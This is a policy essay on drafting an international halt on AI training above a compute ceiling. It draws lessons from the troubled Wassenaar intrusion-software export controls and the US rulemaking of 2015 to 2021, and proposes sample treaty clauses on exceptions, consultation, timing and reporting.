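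Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* quotes him as saying that a discussion about perplexity could further the goals of the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September. On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed "flexible limits" on how far AI may surpass humans. A company would have to show that it could handle the risks of one level before moving to the next. UA.News notes that they did not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

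States have paused development voluntarily too. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, with no treaty and no inspectors. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed two weeks later. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground, where they were hardest to detect. The 1958 pause is a better model for an AI halt than the company pauses, because each government stopped on the understanding that the others would. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose their own dates, and neither pause required the other company or a Chinese one to do anything.

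## What the cyber controls teach about drafting a limit on development

Governments that agreed to stop training AI models would have to define what the ban covered and who was exempt. The Wassenaar members had a similar task with cyber tools in 2013, and they drafted the controls badly enough that the United States took eight years to adopt them. The episode is useful to anyone drafting a halt because many people affected by the controls explained in writing what they thought was wrong with the text.

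### The proposed rule of May 2015

The cyber entries began as proposals from Britain and France. Both governments had faced criticism for letting companies export surveillance tools to authoritarian states, according to *Internet Freedom and Export Controls* (Maurer, 2016).

American officials agreed to the entries without realising how broadly they might apply. Ann Ganzer, who led the US delegation, told a congressional hearing in January 2016 that members had meant to control purpose-built suites that let an operator take over a computer, or take data from it, without the owner's knowledge. "That is what we thought we controlled," she said (transcript in House Oversight Committee, *Wassenaar*, 2016).

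The US government usually turns changes to the Wassenaar list into American rules in about six months. For the cyber controls, it took 17 months to publish even a draft, partly because officials began to doubt the text as they worked on it. Kevin Wolf, the Commerce Department official in charge, explained in *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf* (2016) that officials worried most about entry 4.E.1.c, on know-how for developing intrusion software, which they feared could damage both government and private cybersecurity work. So the department asked for public comments before making the rule final, which Wolf called an unprecedented step for entries agreed at Wassenaar.

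The problem came partly from caution. Wolf said the members had left intrusion software itself off the list because anyone with an infected phone might "export" it by forwarding an email. They controlled the delivery tools and the know-how instead, but people who repair security flaws share that know-how all the time.

*Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, the draft rule BIS published in the Federal Register, required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada. Almost the only exception was for work on behalf of the US government. Officials would look favourably on exports to most American subsidiaries, to established business partners in certain friendly countries, and to the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. They would normally refuse a licence for anything with "rootkit" or "zero-day" capabilities. A rootkit hides an intruder's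 presence on a computer, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker.

Maurer argues that this refusal policy went beyond what the Wassenaar members had agreed. The draft also stated that the controlled know-how included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers", which describes much of what a security company does.

### What the objectors said

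BIS received 264 comments in 60 days, and Wolf called virtually all of them negative. Some commenters said the definition of intrusion software was broad enough to cover programs for removing malware or installing patches. Others worried about penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to attack its own network and report the weaknesses. Commenters also said 4.E.1.c could cripple research, because an engineer can't fix a flaw without discussing how someone might exploit it. The list could cover an explanation of how an exploit worked, even though it did not include the exploit itself.

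At the House Oversight Committee hearing, Cheri McGuire of the security company Symantec said the company held fewer than a dozen relevant licences and would need at least 1,000 more. She put the average time to prepare an application at six months. BIS had estimated that its general form took 58 minutes to fill in, not counting the technical work behind it. Symantec had an interest in a high number and called its count preliminary, but even a tenth of that count would have been a large increase.

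Iain Mulholland of the software company VMware described a flaw that a researcher in Poland had found in one of its products. The researcher's parent company was in the Netherlands, VMware's response team was in the United States and Canada, and the engineers who wrote the patch were in India. Mulholland said sharing information about the flaw would have required licences from Poland to the Netherlands, from each of those countries to the United States, and from the United States to Canada. VMware would have needed several more for foreign employees in its American offices, "just to share information across cubical walls".

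He overstated the number somewhat, because the American draft required no licence for Canada and EU members generally let dual-use items move freely among themselves. But he also left out a licence for sending the details to India, which the draft would probably have required.

His point about foreign staff is harder to answer. People usually report flaws to a shared email address. At VMware, a rotating team answered these emails, and half its members were foreigners or worked outside the United States. A researcher could not know the nationality of whoever would open the message. SecurityWeek reported that four members of Congress had raised the same problem in a July 2015 letter to BIS.

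The department backed down quickly. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) dates the withdrawal of the draft to July 2015, the month the comment period closed. The following January, Wolf told Congress that officials had decided only not to adopt the draft as it stood.

### The attempt to delete the know-how entry

On 1 March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote to the companies and associations that had objected. In the letter, which Maurer quotes, she said the United States had proposed "to eliminate the controls on technology required for the development of 'intrusion software'". For the entries on hardware and delivery tools, she promised only further discussion.

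*Cyber-surveillance export control reform in the United States* (Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin) describes the letter as a promise to seek deletion of all the intrusion software controls. The quoted text is narrower, and *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin and Dana, also reports that the proposal was to delete the know-how control. So the US government tried to remove the entry closest to development and was willing to keep negotiating over the others.

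The members made minor wording changes in December 2016 but refused the American requests. Maurer had predicted this difficulty in March, because most members had already put the entries into their own law and had little reason to reopen them.

A year later, in December 2017, the members agreed to a compromise. They kept 4.E.1.c but exempted two activities from it:

- **Vulnerability disclosure**, which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them.
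- **Cyber incident response**, which means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it.

They also made clear that the tool entries do not cover software that only installs updates with the owner's permission.

Even then, the US agency BIS left the cyber entries out when it adopted the rest of the 2017 list in October 2018. It did not adopt them, including 4.E.1.c, until 2021, together with its broad licence exception.

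In a BIS example of how the exception works, an American expert trains a partner company's security staff in a country of concern, which involves giving them controlled software and information. She needs no licence if only the security staff attend, but she needs one to teach the same lesson if a few officials of that country's government attend too.

### Why the entry closest to development caused the most trouble

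Someone who doubts that states would accept a halt could argue that they resist a rule more the closer it comes to restricting development. American officials were willing, at least in principle, to license sales of finished cyber tools. But when a rule affected the development of those tools, even by limiting only the sharing of know-how, they tried to remove it. A rule that banned development itself would presumably meet much more resistance.

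The simpler explanation is that Wassenaar's members wrote the entry badly and then repaired it. The software industry group BSA (2017) called the cyber provisions well intentioned but "imprecisely drafted". The 2017 exemptions left 4.E.1.c no further from development, yet the United States later adopted it. The objectors had also complained about the tool entries, which are further from development. Security researchers, in a comment hosted by Dartmouth (2015), said that controlling tools designed to "communicate with" intrusion software would hamper their research and training, and they blamed Wassenaar's own wording, not BIS's additions.

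The four-year wait after 2017 is some evidence against this explanation, because fixing the common text was not enough for BIS, which also wanted a generous exception of its own.

A State Department official told the hearing that most other members had applied the entries for over a year "without apparent controversy". That could mean the wording was workable or that governments were not applying it strictly. Italy gave Hacking Team, one of the companies the entries targeted, a blanket licence to export worldwide, according to testimony by McGuire that Maurer quotes.

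Poor wording explains more of the American dispute than how close the controls came to development, but the two are connected. An official can judge the sale of a finished spyware suite, but an explanation of a software flaw may help one person write a patch and another plan an attack. The earlier a rule applies, the less evidence there is to distinguish a dangerous project from a useful one. The members dealt with this problem by looking at who receives the information and why. That won't work for a training halt, which applies before there is a model for anyone to receive.

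The dispute also can't show how hard companies would fight a real limit on development, because 4.E.1.c never stopped anyone from building anything. The objectors feared delays and paperwork, whereas an AI company under a halt would lose its next product.

### Protecting defensive work in the first draft

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added exemptions to protect defenders four years after they wrote the cyber controls. The drafters of a halt on AI development should protect defenders from the start, but they can't copy the Wassenaar exemptions.

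Commenters told the Commerce Department that a penetration tester's tools have to avoid detection, defeat protections and extract data, just as an attacker's do. The tester, unlike the attacker, has the network owner's consent. An export rule can take that consent into account because it covers a particular transfer for a particular use. A training run has no target whose owner could consent. A general model that learns to find flaws so that people can fix them has also learned to find flaws that attackers can exploit, and companies with very different intentions may end up with much the same weights.

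It is therefore safer to protect defensive *use* of existing models, and defensive training below the limit, than to make an exception above it. A clause could read:

> Any person may use a model trained before the halt to find and repair flaws in computer systems, and may train a model below the ceiling for that purpose. Nobody may train above the ceiling for a defensive purpose unless a joint panel approves the run in advance, with the consent of its American and Chinese members. The weights of any model trained this way must remain at a site that inspectors monitor.

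The panel is necessary because national exceptions would undo a halt. BIS could write a broad exception into its own rule without harming other Wassenaar members much, since each state already decides its own exports. Under a halt, if each government could exempt defensive training, every military laboratory would call its next model defensive. But a panel on which rivals hold vetoes might never approve an exemption. Defenders would then have to rely on existing models, which is tolerable if attackers are limited to the same ones but much worse if one party is cheating. The agreement should therefore let the other parties resume training once inspectors confirm a breach.

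The drafters would also have to decide how to count further training of an existing model. If the ceiling applied to each run separately, a developer could train a model in ten stages, each just below the ceiling. Counting all the computation used to train a model would prevent this, but it would also stop defenders from updating any model already over the ceiling when the halt began.

A small allowance for further training would help. With a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP before the halt might be allowed another 1 per cent, or 5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is more than OpenAI is thought to have used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and a developer could use it to teach the model to attack networks. An allowance small enough to be safe might therefore be too small to be useful, and I expect the parties would argue more about the allowance than about the principle.

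### Consulting the people a halt would bind

American officials did consult the Commerce Department's technical advisory committees before 2013, but the committees did not foresee the problem either. Wolf said the first questions made clear that security specialists understood the terms differently from export control officials and the other Wassenaar members. Civil society groups complained more broadly about opaque consultation in a February 2017 letter sent through Privacy International (2017). Ruohonen and Kimppa recommend involving a wider range of people and using terms already established in the industry and in computer science.

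The advice about terms favours a ceiling in FLOP over one based on "offensive cyber capability". Computer scientists have no agreed definition of that phrase, and a drafter who wrote one could easily repeat the mistakes of 2013. Ruohonen and Kimppa point out that the Wassenaar text lists firewalls among the tools that intrusion software evades, even though a firewall, like intrusion software, extracts data from a network.

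The advice about consultation applies less well to a halt on AI development. Most of the companies that objected in 2015 did not sell spyware to governments, so officials could satisfy them without giving up the purpose of the controls. A halt would target AI developers themselves. They know better than anyone how a company might disguise a training run and which harmless work a definition would catch, but they also have the most to gain from a weak rule.

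Consultation also gives them warning. An exporter who learned of the cyber rule in advance could at most hurry a few sales. An AI developer could use a 60-day comment period to start its largest run. The drafters could handle both problems together:

> The parties publish the proposed definitions and exemptions and accept comments for 60 days. They may change the definitions and exemptions in response, but not the ceiling. During those 60 days nobody may begin a run above the ceiling.

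Mistakes will still get through, and Wassenaar took four years to correct its own. Maurer describes a choice between broad wording, which lasts longer but requires people to trust the government not to apply it too strictly, and narrow wording, which soon needs revision. A halt could use broad wording and let a technical panel exclude work that the parties never meant to cover, such as a very large weather model. Each exclusion would lapse after a year unless the parties confirmed it, so a bad one would not become permanent by neglect.

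### Starting everywhere on the same day

The EU adopted the 2013 cyber entries in October 2014 and brought them into force on 31 December. The United States followed almost seven years later. Lichtenbaum and colleagues attribute part of this gap to differences in legal systems, since the Wassenaar list takes effect automatically in some countries, while American agencies review each change and often reword it. Korzak concludes that the gap limited or delayed any effect the controls might have had.

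Because of the gap, a European exporter might need a licence for a tool that an American competitor could sell without one under these entries. That was unfair but hardly dangerous, whereas in a halt, a state that was slow to change its law would keep training while the others had stopped. Finke assumes that America leads China by only seven months, so a delay of that length would equal the whole lead.

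This lesson therefore matters more for a halt than it did for Wassenaar. A clause that applied it would also have to cover the period between signing and taking effect. Otherwise, if governments signed on 1 January and the halt began on 1 July, a developer could start a 100-day training run on 1 February and finish in mid-May.

> The halt takes effect for all parties on the same day, after the United States and China have each shown that their law forbids runs above the ceiling. From the day of signature until then, each party ensures that nobody on its territory begins such a run. If the halt has not taken effect within nine months, this obligation ends.

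The interim promise is the weak point, because a government may have no legal power to stop a company before its legislature acts. Until then, it might have to rely on voluntary pauses like those of 2026. The nine-month limit keeps one slow legislature from holding everyone else to the interim promise indefinitely, but it also lets a government end the agreement by doing nothing.

A halt would require a common reading of the text as well as a common date. At the hearing, McGuire said that Symantec was holding back a product already released in one country while its lawyers worked out what the rules required. Each government can settle such questions for its own spyware exporters, but the parties to a halt would need one body to give binding answers, for example on whether a model's practice runs during reinforcement learning count towards its total.

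### Publishing what officials decide

More than a decade after the cyber entries were added, outsiders still can't easily tell how governments have applied them. Korzak calls for systematic data on applications, approvals and denials, because without it nobody can compare national practice or judge whether the controls work. European licensing records for 2015 would also have helped to settle the American dispute, because they could have shown whether security companies in Europe were filing hundreds of applications, as Symantec expected to do.

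Maurer suggested requiring companies to notify the government of some exports without needing its approval, then using a few years of those reports to write a better-targeted control. Governments preparing a halt could require similar notifications, but a few years is too long to wait if AI keeps advancing at its present pace. They could start collecting reports of large training runs now, before they agree on anything else, and would then know roughly how many projects a given ceiling would stop.

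Under the halt itself, there would be fewer decisions to publish than under an export control, because a run above the ceiling is simply forbidden. The figures that matter would be about exceptions and runs that come close to the limit:

> Each party reports every run above one-tenth of the ceiling before the run begins. Every three months the joint panel publishes the number and size of these runs, the exceptions it granted or refused, and its reasons. It does not publish training methods or the location of military sites.

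If the panel approved two defensive runs in the first year and twenty in the third, everyone could see that the exception was undermining the limit. The drawback of keeping the methods secret is that researchers outside government could not fully check the panel's reasoning. But publishing a method that made training more efficient would help anyone trying to break the limit. Publishing spyware licensing data carries much less of this risk, because a count of approved sales would not help anyone write an exploit.
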